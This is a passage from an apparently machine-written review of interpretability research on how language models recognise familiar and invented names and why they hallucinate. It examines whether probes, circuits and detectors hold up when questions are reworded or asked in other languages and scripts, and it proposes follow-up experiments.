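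The researchers also found that attention heads that attended strongly to the distinguishing token appeared in the circuit when the error rate fell, and that some of them dropped out when it rose. In one case, the right answer overtook the common one at layer 5, where one such head passed information to the MLP. The model therefore errs partly because it gives too little attention to the token that should change its answer.

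These results bear on familiarity because the exception is no rarer than any single ordinary case. The common answer is frequent even though the individual tokens that lead to it are not. A model can therefore make this mistake even when the "names" are equally familiar.

Huang and colleagues repeated the same exceptions until the models had learned them. In ordinary training text, though, a rare fact may appear only a few times, so the recovery that always occurred in the experiment may never occur for such a fact.

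They also fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model on made-up facts in ordinary language, found an exception it got wrong, and removed connections until it gave the right answer. Removing connections adds no facts, so the model had presumably stored the answer already. But they chose which connections to keep by how well those connections favoured that answer, so the result is less striking than it sounds.

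#### How common is competition?

*When the Wrong Key Wins* sorts errors into four types, using repeated answers and separate tests of what the model knows. The table compares the scientist questions with the quiz questions in TriviaQA.

| Type of error | Scientist questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | 43.0% | 37.4% |
| The model has learned something false | 5.4% | 47.6% |
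| A competing association in the prompt wins | 34.7% | 11.2% |
| The answer changes from one attempt to the next | 15.3% | 2.4% |

The rules for assigning types differ between the two sets, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, competition is much less common in the quiz questions than in the scientist questions, which the researchers designed to provoke it. A prompt that asks one thing about one person offers fewer misleading cues. But some of the 47.6% may be errors like Obama and Chicago, where the misleading association comes from the name itself.

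### One misfiring signal or separate mechanisms?

One view is that all these errors come from a single familiarity mechanism that misfires. The model recognises a name, treats this as evidence that it can answer, and then gives whatever answer seems most plausible. This is a simple explanation of the difference between Karpathy and Batson. It also fits the results of refusal training in Llama, which affected associated errors and correct answers almost equally, as we would expect if recognition determines whether the model answers.

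But this view explains only why a model answers instead of refusing. Pythia, GPT-J and the Llama model that Cheang and colleagues studied are base models with no assistant training, so they have no learned default refusal for recognition to switch off. Yet they make the same kinds of mistake. The scientist questions pose a similar problem because the prompt asks the model to pick one of two names, and familiarity with both does not help it choose.

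Alternatively, missing facts and competing facts may cause errors through separate mechanisms. Yu and colleagues' patching results support this most directly, and the random-token experiment shows that competition can produce errors without any difference in familiarity. However, the two mechanisms are probably not fully separate. In Yu and colleagues' data, attention in the late layers failed to favour the right answer in enrichment errors too, which makes sense because attention cannot select a fact that the early layers never supplied.

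The two views are compatible if recognition affects whether a model answers, and missing or competing facts affect the content of its answer. Together they fit the evidence better than either does alone. They would also explain why detectors trained on invented names might work poorly on familiar ones. Such detectors would learn to detect when a model doesn't recognise a name, but the model does recognise the names in these errors.

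The evidence for the recognition step in familiar names still comes mainly from the Karpathy prompt. A larger test could collect several hundred wrong answers about well-known people and use separate questions to sort them into errors from missing facts and errors from competing facts. Researchers could then suppress the "known answer" features for each error and for correct answers about the same people. If the features reflect only recognition, the model should start refusing at about the same level of suppression in all three groups. If they carry information about the particular fact, the correct answers should need the most suppression before the model refuses.

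## Do the findings hold when the question is reworded?

Most of the studies so far put every name into one or two fixed questions. An explanation of how a model handles unfamiliar names should hold when the question changes, but how much should stay the same depends on the kind of change. The table starts from the question "Which sport does Michael Batkin play?"

| Change | Example | What should stay the same if the explanation is right |
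|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Michael Batkin plays which sport?" | the output, the components that produce it, and the effect of altering them |
| Task format | "Does Michael Batkin play tennis, golf or chess?" | the components that respond to the name, though others may produce the answer |
| Presupposition | "Is there an athlete called Michael Batkin?" | the causal effect of the familiarity signal: raising it should lead to "yes" here and to a named sport in the original |

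A model can produce the same output for two wordings of a question through different components, and the same component can function differently in each. The best evidence for a shared mechanism is therefore an intervention that has the same effect under both wordings.

### Does it exist, or what does it mean?

Jung and Gonen asked several kinds of question about the invented concepts in PhantomBench. On average, the six main models accepted a concept in 16.2% of answers when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant, which assumes that it means something. The rate was about 22% for questions about dates and about 29% for questions about places.

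These averages hide large differences between models. The table shows how often four models accepted invented entities, such as festivals and elections. GPT-OSS 20B is an open reasoning model from OpenAI, run here at its low reasoning setting.

| | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
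| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |

GPT-OSS is slightly more reliable than Llama in the first column, but in the last it is more than 20 times as likely as Llama to accept an invented event. The pattern can also change with the kind of concept. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results for entities hardly varied with the wording, but it accepted only 2.8% of invented technical terms when asked if they existed and explained 35.0% of them when asked what they meant. Llama accepted 14.3% of the terms when asked if they existed and only 0.9% when asked for a date.

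Each question form can give misleading results. A model could score perfectly on existence questions by answering "no" to every unfamiliar phrase, including rare real ones. A low rate on date questions can also mislead, because an answer that treats the concept as real but says it has no date can count as an abstention. Llama may therefore decline to date a term like "pericline circuit" while still treating it as real. Its rate of 26.4% when asked what such terms mean suggests that this happens fairly often.

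A familiarity signal that depended only on the name could not explain GPT-OSS's jump from 4.7% to 80.4%, because the invented names were the same in every column. The signal may stay the same while a "where" question pushes the model harder towards an answer, as in the commit-abstain circuit of Nguyen and colleagues. Or the wording may change how the model processes the name. PhantomBench cannot distinguish between these explanations because it records only what models write.

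### Changing the task

In the Batkin experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologised when the question came as a chat message but wrote "Pickleball" when it came as an unfinished sentence. A refusal circuit found in the chat format may therefore have little effect when the model is completing a sentence.

In *Investigating Symbolic Triggers of Hallucination in Gemma Models Across HaluEval and TruthfulQA*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2025) compared formats more systematically. They took 100 questions from each of two hallucination datasets and turned each into an open question, a multiple-choice question and an "odd one out" puzzle. They then tested three sizes of Gemma 2 on all three versions. Overall, wrong answers fell from 79.0% in the smallest model to 63.9% in the largest.

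The paper contradicts itself about which question format produces the most hallucinations. According to its introduction and conclusion, open questions do, but according to its results section, multiple choice is consistently worse. The raw rates would be hard to compare anyway, because random guessing gets a third of the multiple-choice questions right, with one right option and two wrong ones, but is nearly always wrong on open questions.

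Lamba and colleagues also measured how much attention the models paid to names. In layer 20 of the smallest model, the average was 0.0082 for open questions and 0.0051 for multiple choice, and they link lower attention to more hallucination. But the attention from any one position adds up to 1, so listing the options in the prompt leaves less for each token. In layer 10, the average was lower for open questions (0.0147) than for multiple choice (0.0177). The researchers did not alter the attention to see whether the answers changed, so the study doesn't show whether the formats use the same mechanism.

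### When wording looked like a property of cities

Brzezinka tested whether models represent familiarity the same way for different kinds of entity. He trained a probe to separate famous from invented names in one domain, such as writers, and applied it to another. The probes transferred almost perfectly between athletes, writers and musicians, with AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.998. All the large drops involved cities. The worst was in the 7B model, where a probe trained on cities reached only 0.637 on athletes.

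Brzezinka asked "Kim jest X?" ("Who is X?") about people and "Czym jest X?" ("What is X?") about cities. The difference between the results for familiar people and familiar places could therefore have come from the wording of the question rather than from how models represent them. To check, he repeated the experiment for cities and writers with a question that suits both, "Co wiesz o X?" ("What do you know about X?").

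| Transfer with the shared question (AUROC) | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on writers, tested on cities | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Trained on cities, tested on writers | 0.978 | 0.918 | 0.825 | 0.816 |

The first row shows the clearest case in this literature of researchers nearly mistaking an effect of wording for a property of entities. When the question was the same for both writers and cities, a probe trained only on writers could separate famous cities from invented ones almost without error.

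The wording must have done more than shift all the activations by a fixed amount. A linear probe scores a prompt by $w^{\top}x$, where $x$ is the activation vector and $w$ the direction it has learned. If a new question added the same vector $t$ to every prompt, the scores would become

$$w^{\top}(x + t) = w^{\top}x + w^{\top}t$$

If rewording the question moved every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC would not change. The AUROC can fall only if the rewording changes the difference in scores between famous and invented names, or the spread of scores within each group.

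The second row shows that probes trained on cities still transferred poorly to writers, especially in the larger models, which is harder to explain. Brzezinka suggests that the activations for places form a tighter cluster, so a probe fitted to them learns a narrower rule, but he has not tested this. The worst drops in the original experiment were also from cities to writers. The shared question therefore explains the poor transfer into cities, but perhaps only part of the poor transfer out of them. He tried one alternative question, in two of the four domains.

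### Is the information lost, or has it moved?

A probe can fail on a new wording because the model no longer encodes the property, or because the model encodes it along a different direction. Training a new probe on the new wording can distinguish these two cases. Bielik still encoded the property, since probes trained and tested within one domain scored 0.99 or more with the shared question.

Small changes in wording may not affect the findings. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested signals for whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Five variations of the prompt template made little difference to either probes or sparse autoencoder features.

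Larger changes can weaken the information itself. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained probes to separate true from false statements, then added typos or stray punctuation, or rearranged the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so the old direction was not the issue. As a measure of how unusual the text had become, they used perplexity:

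$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

Here $p(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to each of the $N$ tokens, given the tokens before it. Perplexity is 1 if the model gives every token a probability of 1, and it rises as these probabilities fall.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes started with AUROCs of at least 0.96 on the simplest dataset, but these fell as perplexity rose. They fell about as steeply for exam questions the model had answered correctly in their normal form, so a correct answer to one wording doesn't guarantee a stable signal. With new probes, negated statements did not cause this decline. Earlier researchers had found that probes trained on ordinary statements fail on negated ones, but this now seems to be a fault of those probes rather than a loss of information in the model.

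This evidence applies only loosely to invented names. Haller and colleagues studied truth rather than familiarity, and they acknowledge that they did not test natural paraphrases. A typo can also fall inside a name, and it is reasonable for a model not to recognise a misspelt name, so a test of wording has to keep the name unchanged.

### Does the same circuit do the work?

Researchers have studied this most thoroughly on a small task unrelated to hallucination. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues described a circuit of attention heads that finds the repeated name, suppresses it and outputs the other one.

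In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added the sentence "Mary was happy" to the prompt, so both names appeared twice. This changes more than the wording, but it is a good test because the method the circuit supposedly uses no longer gives an answer. The table shows the log-probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one. In the last column, the prompt mentions Mary a third time.

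| | Original prompt | Mary twice | Mary three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 3.48 | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| Original circuit alone | 3.12 | 2.72 | 3.17 |
| Circuit found for the new prompt | – | 1.62 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better on the new prompts than the model it came from because of how researchers test circuits. They replace the activity on every path outside the circuit with an average, which here removed the information that Mary's name was repeated and left the circuit with only John to suppress. The circuit therefore gave the right answer for a reason that doesn't apply in the full model. A hallucination circuit could pass a test of its outputs on reworded prompts in the same misleading way.

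Nainani and colleagues then looked for the circuits that the model uses on the new prompts. These circuits kept all 26 components and all 110 connections of the original circuit and added 10 or 20 connections. The overlap is high partly because the search began with the original circuit and restored connections to it. But when the researchers searched all the heads again, they found that the same ones were most important.

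#### Much less overlap in later studies

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion, partly from the same model. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits' sets of connections, $A$ and $B$, by the share they have in common:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

On prompts testing subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups depending on the sentence template. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but those from different groups shared almost no connections. Based on a circuit from another prompt, one change should have encouraged plural verbs, but it encouraged singular ones. Wu and colleagues argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase the task in endless ways.

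Milder rewording has less effect. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that rate sentences on a scale. It reworded the instruction but kept the labels around it, for example turning a question about how acceptable a sentence is into a request to rate it. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits found with the old and new wording shared 74.9% of their connections. Two circuits found from different halves of the data, with no rewording, shared 65–70%, so the rewording made no more difference than a new sample would.

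Another difference is that Nainani and colleagues' strongest result is about whole attention heads, while Wu and colleagues compared individual connections. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows how both results could be right. On the John and Mary task, the same heads receive systematically different signals when the prompt's structure changes, so two circuits can consist of the same heads and still identify the name in different ways.

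Rewording a prompt may also change some of a circuit's connections and leave others the same. *Query Circuits* (2025) built circuits of about 500 connections from several paraphrases of one prompt. Only 66 connections appeared in all of them and in a circuit averaged over 1,000 prompts. Another 23 were missing only from the circuit for the original wording, so a researcher who used that wording alone would have overlooked them. The Batkin graph comes from a single wording, so some of its features may depend on the phrase "Which sport does ... play?" rather than on unfamiliar names in general.

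### A minimal paraphrase test

A direct test would put the same famous, obscure and invented names into several wordings of one question. About 200 names per group would be enough to start, with half used to find the familiarity signal and half to test it. The wordings need to be split the same way. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this in its experiments on verb agreement, using separate templates and words to choose features and to test them. It also keeps only prompts that have the same number of tokens, with corresponding words in the same positions.

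A language model can write the paraphrases. For *AlignSAE* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was told to write two new questions for each fact, using the person's exact name. Its phrasing was often indirect, so someone should check that each new question asks for the same thing as the original and assumes nothing more. In Polish, rewording can also change the name itself. After "Co wiesz o" ("What do you know about"), "Warszawa" normally becomes "Warszawie".

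The number of wordings matters as much as the number of names. If a signal fails on a share $f$ of all possible wordings, it will pass $k$ randomly chosen ones with probability $(1-f)^k$. After $k$ successes and no failures, a researcher can therefore be 95% confident only that

$$f \leq 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

If a finding holds in every one of a random sample of new wordings, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of wordings where it fails is 95% for one wording, 26% for ten and 14% for twenty. Testing one new wording therefore rules out almost nothing. Ten seems a reasonable minimum, and with 300 test names that takes only 3,000 short prompts.

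#### Why the obscure names matter

Suppose that rewording changes how often the hypothetical "unfamiliar" feature from the earlier worked example is active:

| Wording | Famous | Obscure | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who is X?" | 10% | 70% | 90% |
| "Tell me who X is." | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| "What do you know about X?" | 10% | 30% | 90% |

The second wording raises every figure by ten points, so the gaps between groups stay the same. That would disrupt a detector with a fixed threshold, but it wouldn't change what the feature responds to. Under the third wording, the feature responds to most obscure people's names as it does to famous ones, so it is closer to a signal of non-existence. A test using only famous and invented names would miss this change, because the figures for those two groups are the same as in the first row.

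A simple model keeps these effects apart. For group $g$ and wording $w$, the feature's activity is

$$s_{gw} = \mu + \alpha_g + \beta_w + \gamma_{gw}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_g$ the effect of the group, $\beta_w$ the effect of the wording on all names alike, and $\gamma_{gw}$ whatever the wording does to one group in particular. A signal survives rewording if $\gamma_{gw}$ is small compared with the differences between groups. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats rewording and resampling as separate sources of variation in circuits. The same precaution applies here: the researcher should also measure how much $s_{gw}$ varies between two random halves of the names under one wording.

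#### Testing the causal effect

Stable activity would still not show that the signal has the same effect under each wording. To test this, a researcher could adapt Che and Li's swapping method by copying the activations at the end of an invented name in "Who is X?" to the end of a famous name in "Tell me who X is", then measuring how much refusals rise. If the signal has the same effect under both wordings, the rise should be about as large as when both prompts use "Tell me who X is". As a control, the researcher could copy activations from a different famous name in "Who is X?", which changes the wording and the person but not the familiarity.

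Repeating the swap with obscure names would show whether any difference between obscure and invented names depends on the question. A question about whether the person exists could then replace the second wording. If the copied activations carry a general signal that the name is unfamiliar, they should make the model less likely to say that the famous person exists.

The model has to refuse sometimes for this to work, which rules out Bielik with its present prompt. Brzezinka notes that he has not tried removing the request for a one-sentence answer, or telling the models to say when they are unsure. The first half of the test, on how activity varies with wording, needs no refusals, so Brzezinka could extend his comparison of questions to the obscure names already on his lists.

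## Do the findings hold in other languages?

A model's training data contains different amounts of text about the same person in different languages. The ski jumper Adam Małysz is a national celebrity in Poland, and Polish text presumably mentions him far more often than Vietnamese text does, but the facts about him are the same in both. Asking about him in Polish and then in Vietnamese therefore changes the model's exposure to the subject without changing the person, whereas a famous person and an obscure one also differ in their names, careers and much else.

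In Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, even his name consists of entirely different tokens. An invented name doesn't vary in exposure between languages, because no text in any language mentions its bearer. Only its plausibility may vary. For example, "Roman Lewandowicz" sounds like an athlete's name in Polish, but perhaps just like a foreigner's name in Vietnamese.

A familiarity signal may respond to a particular string, such as "Małysz" in Latin letters, or to how much text in the language of the question mentions the person. Or it may come from a representation of the person that all languages share, in which case Małysz should stay familiar in any language in which the model can tell who he is.

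### Shared concepts and language-specific answers

In the study that produced the Jordan and Batkin graphs, Anthropic researchers also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a simple prompt asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites accounted for most of the computation in all three languages, while other features tracked the language and selected the right word in it. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three simplified graphs. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in the language of each prompt. In every language, the swap needed about four times the features' normal activity to work.

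These experiments used common words such as "small" and "petit" rather than names, so the model's exposure hardly differs between the prompts. The team also found that translated paragraphs activate many of the same features in the middle layers. But the Jordan and Batkin prompts were in English, and the study doesn't show whether the "unknown name" features would respond to Batkin in Chinese.

Research on factual recall suggests a similar division. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) patched activations between prompts in ten languages. In models that write from left to right, information about what the question asks reached the last position before information about the language. The paper concludes that models represent names and questions in a form that works across languages, but produce the answer in a language-specific step. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), which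 uses 2,862 facts in six languages, proposes that models recall facts through an English-centred mechanism, and that late layers convert the result into the target language. If so, a model could fail in Korean because the Korean name doesn't engage the recall mechanism, or because the conversion goes wrong.

### Right in one language and wrong in another

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested the first possibility. They asked 12 models about 2,619 facts in 17 languages and compared every pair of languages. Gemma 3 12B was right in both languages 64% of the time, and the smallest OLMo 2 model 12%. The researchers also asked each model to translate the names of each fact's subject and answer. When a model could translate neither name in either direction, it answered correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time.

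Some of that link is unsurprising, since a model with poor Korean will fail at both translation and recall. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers kept the question in its original language and added the subject's English name in brackets. Average recall rose from 43% to 56% in OLMo 2 13B, whose training text is mostly English, and from 73% to 76% in Gemma 3 12B. The English name may make some answers easier to guess, but it doesn't state the fact. The models had probably stored many of these facts but could not recall them from the name in the original language.

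How often a fact appears in the training text also matters. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, covered 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents in OLMo 7B's training text that mention both the subject and the answer. The logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of correct recall. That correlation must describe groups of facts rather than single ones, because a simple cut-off on the count predicted whether individual answers were correct with only 60% accuracy in Spanish and 84% in Greek.

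OLMo also got some facts below the cut-off right, 190 in Greek and 384 in Catalan. The researchers attribute most of these to transfer from English, which they found to be limited and mostly confined to certain relations involving named entities. Even this may overstate transfer, because the cut-off was 483 documents for Greek and 2,506 for Catalan, so some of the "rare" facts were fairly common. Languages that share an alphabet also share many names, so a count of documents containing "France" and "Paris" includes both English and French ones. Only languages with their own script give a clean measure of exposure.

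Together, the two studies fit a mixture of the accounts. A model can store a fact in a form it can use in several languages, but how well it recalls the fact from a particular name depends on what it has read in the language being used.

### The same person in two scripts

In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested the same people's names in different scripts. They collected 601 pairs of names for the same person, such as a stage name and a birth name, with a conventional spelling of each in Devanagari and in Latin letters. They asked models whether the two names belonged to one person. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered yes.

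| Language of the question | Both names in Devanagari | Both names in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 8.5% | 35.1% |
| Hindi | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| English | 28.2% | 56.3% |

Script and question language both affect accuracy. When the same names are kept in Devanagari, asking the question in English instead of Marathi more than triples the share of correct answers.

Qwen splits a Devanagari name into about three times as many tokens as a Latin one, which might explain its worse answers. Automatically converting the names into Latin letters cut the average from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4, depending on the method, but did not reliably improve the answers. Using the conventional Latin spelling did restore them. The automatic methods had produced that spelling for fewer than 5% of the names, so Qwen apparently needs the spelling that appeared in its training data, not just Latin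 letters. This favours the string account, at least for this task.

However, most of the loss comes from Qwen answering "yes" too rarely. It almost never matched two different people in either script, and its scores still ranked true pairs well above false ones. Under Marathi questions, the AUROC was only 0.037 lower in Devanagari than in Latin letters. Adding one constant to the score for "yes" raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on true and false pairs, from 0.525 to 0.879. Conversely, Gemma 2 2B accepted most pairs, including false ones. If a model's refusal rate changes with the script, its threshold for refusing could likewise have shifted while the familiarity signal stayed largely intact.

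Gopal and colleagues copied activations from other prompts into a Marathi prompt with Devanagari names. When the source prompt had Latin names, this moved Qwen towards "yes" by 6.26 if the source question was in English and 5.97 if it was in Marathi. When the source prompt had an English question and Devanagari names, the shift was only 0.11. On a small number of pairs, the useful information therefore depended on the script of the names and transferred between question languages with little difference in effect. But patching at the second name also had the larger effect when the names were made up, so Qwen may be comparing two names there rather than recognising a person. The researchers did not ask for facts about anyone.

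### Do detectors carry over?

The closest study to the question of unfamiliar names is *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, by Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025). They trained probes at the last token of a question to separate questions with true premises from questions with false ones, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" The questions were in eight languages, including English, Chinese, Khmer and Lao. At the layer of Qwen2.5-7B where probes transferred best, a probe trained on English was 89% accurate in English and 79% accurate in Khmer. Probes trained on Khmer lost less accuracy when tested on other languages.

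Part of the loss comes from a constant offset between languages, which the researchers removed by moving the average activation of the new language onto that of the training language:

$$x' = x + (\mu_{\text{train}} - \mu_{\text{new}})$$

In a test with English, Thai and Chinese, this raised accuracy in a new language from 53% to 76% at layer 4. At layer 18, accuracy was already 86% and hardly changed. The middle layers therefore largely align the languages without this step, as in the Anthropic study. As with rewording, such an offset leaves the AUROC unchanged but can lower a probe's accuracy, so accuracy alone can make a signal look more language-specific than it is.

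The model's answers varied much more across languages. Without a hint that something might be wrong, Qwen2.5-7B handled 31% of the false-premise questions correctly in English, 8% in Khmer and fewer than 1% in Lao.

Xiao and colleagues also built a set with invented entities, in English, Chinese, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. Probes separated questions about them from questions about real entities with 93% to 97% accuracy, and a single axis in layer 19 appeared to mark existence in all five languages. This result is weaker because GPT-4o made up the entities and wrote most of the test questions about them, while the questions about real entities came from existing datasets. A probe could therefore learn the style of the question instead of whether the entity exists. The researchers also fitted the axis to all five languages at once, which is easier than fitting it in one language and testing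 it in another. The set also has no separate group of obscure real names.

#### Wrong answers in English and Arabic

In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) studied wrong answers instead. They tested six models with Arabic ability on three sets of questions: TruthfulQA, an English benchmark about common misconceptions; an Arabic translation of 772 of its questions; and HalluScore, a separate set of 827 Arabic questions on subjects such as history, science and culture. GPT-4o marked the answers, and its marks matched a human annotator's on 91% of a sample of 180.

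The detector was a small neural network with three kinds of input, all taken while the model generated its answer. The first was how much the hidden vectors changed between layers, in direction and in the spread of their values. The second was the same comparison for attention. The third summarised how the token probabilities varied over the answer. The table shows the AUROC on TruthfulQA, with the training language first.

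| Model | English to English | Arabic to English | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 0.699 | 0.573 | 0.647 | 0.507 |
| SILMA 9B | 0.700 | 0.439 | 0.789 | 0.433 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.673 | 0.660 | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.715 | 0.664 | 0.794 | 0.634 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.698 | 0.597 | 0.706 | 0.667 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.829 | 0.573 | 0.760 | 0.734 |

Training the detector in the other language lowered its average AUROC from 0.719 to 0.584 for English answers and from 0.745 to 0.626 for Arabic ones. Phi-4-mini lost practically nothing in either direction, although Alansari and colleagues write that performance fell in every model. In SILMA, which its developers optimised for Arabic, the detector did no better than chance. Each test set had only about 200 questions, so any single figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.08, and the averages are more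 reliable than the ranking of models.

The cross-language figures also benefit from rescaling. Arabic token probabilities are generally lower, so the researchers rescaled each language's inputs separately, using the test answers as a group. A detector that processed one Arabic answer at a time could not do this.

Detectors trained on Arabic TruthfulQA handled the different subject matter of HalluScore, which is also in Arabic, better than detectors trained on English TruthfulQA, averaging 0.699 against 0.650. They even scored slightly above detectors trained on HalluScore itself, which averaged 0.681. The HalluScore results are shaky, though, because the published scores imply that only about nine of Phi-4-mini's 206 test answers were free of hallucination, which is too few to judge a detector.

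Hidden vectors were the most useful input within a language, but across languages a detector without them scored 3.2 points higher on average than one with all three inputs. The layer-to-layer changes that accompany a wrong answer therefore seem to differ between English and Arabic.

None of these figures comes from a set of invented entities. TruthfulQA's questions are mostly about familiar things, and a typical error repeats a common misconception. The study therefore provides evidence about how well signs of error transfer between languages, but little about recognition of names.

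#### Known-entity latents

Ferrando and colleagues did not compare their latents across languages, and none of the multilingual studies above did so either. Anyone who makes this comparison will have to choose the autoencoder carefully. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English text represent connections between languages weakly or lose them. If a known-entity latent from such an autoencoder did not activate on a name in Thai, the model might still recognise the person.

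### What a study in one language can show

Brzezinka's Polish results show that a familiarity signal isn't unique to English. They can't show what kind of exposure produces it, because every prompt was in Polish and the study considered only fame in Polish text. His famous names include Fryderyk Chopin, who is known worldwide, and people like Małysz, whose fame is more local.

Brzezinka could use that mixture for an easy first experiment by asking the same questions in English and checking whether the local celebrities move towards the obscure group while Chopin does not. Polish and English share an alphabet, so most names would keep their spelling and only the language of the question would change. Bielik is a Polish-first model with presumably weaker English, so the experiment should test whether local names drop further than international ones, not just whether there is a general drop.

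### Crossing language with local fame

A full test needs four groups, for example 200 people known mainly from Japanese text, 200 known mainly from English text, 200 who are obscure in both languages, and 200 who are invented. OLMo would be a good model to start with because researchers can count the names in its training text. They can count Japanese and English mentions separately because the two languages use different scripts.

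*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) describes ParaNames, a source of spellings that contains about 140 million names for 16.8 million entities in more than 400 languages. Someone who reads both scripts still needs to check the paired spellings. Gopal and colleagues had to rebuild their first dataset because some entries paired two different names of a person instead of two spellings of one name.

Each name should appear in both scripts and in both question languages. For a baseball player whom Japanese text mentions often and English text hardly at all, the three accounts predict different levels of familiarity:

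| Question | Script of the name | Familiar string | Exposure in the question's language | Shared representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japanese | high | high | high |
| Japanese | Latin | low | high | high |
| English | Japanese | high | low | high |
| English | Latin | low | low | high |

The last column applies only if the model can connect the two spellings. Asking the model to translate the name, as Liu and colleagues did, would test this. If it can't translate the name, even a shared representation can't make the Latin spelling familiar.

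English questions might also make every name look more familiar, simply because the model has read more English. Comparing the two groups of people removes this effect. With each name kept in its home script, the researcher would calculate

$$I = (s_{J,\text{ja}} - s_{J,\text{en}}) - (s_{E,\text{ja}} - s_{E,\text{en}})$$

where $s_{J,\text{en}}$ is the average signal for people famous in Japanese when the question is in English, and so on. If English adds ten points to everyone, $I$ is zero. If the first group falls from 80 to 50 when the question changes from Japanese to English, and the second rises from 50 to 80, $I$ is 60. Only the account based on exposure in the question's language predicts a large positive value. The string account predicts that the signal will change with the script, which the researcher can measure separately by keeping the question fixed.

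The invented names don't appear in the training data in any language, so they show how much the signal changes between languages for reasons other than exposure. If they look more familiar in one language, the cause must be their plausibility or spelling. If the signal changes by the same amount for the obscure real names, those causes are enough to explain that change too.

The same prompts could also separate familiarity with a person from knowledge of a fact about them. The model will answer some questions correctly in Japanese but incorrectly in English. Each such pair involves the same person and the same fact, so it is more closely matched than a pair of questions about different people. If the signal stays high when the answer is wrong, it indicates that the model recognizes the person, not that it knows the answer. Copying activations from the end of the name in the Japanese prompt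 into the English prompt would then test whether the signal affects recall or refusal. Testing refusal would require a version of OLMo trained as an assistant.

Researchers have run parts of this design separately. Xiao and colleagues transferred probes between languages, Gopal and colleagues changed the script, and Liu and colleagues counted exposure by language. None of these studies measured a familiarity signal for obscure real names in more than one language, and none varied language and local fame together.
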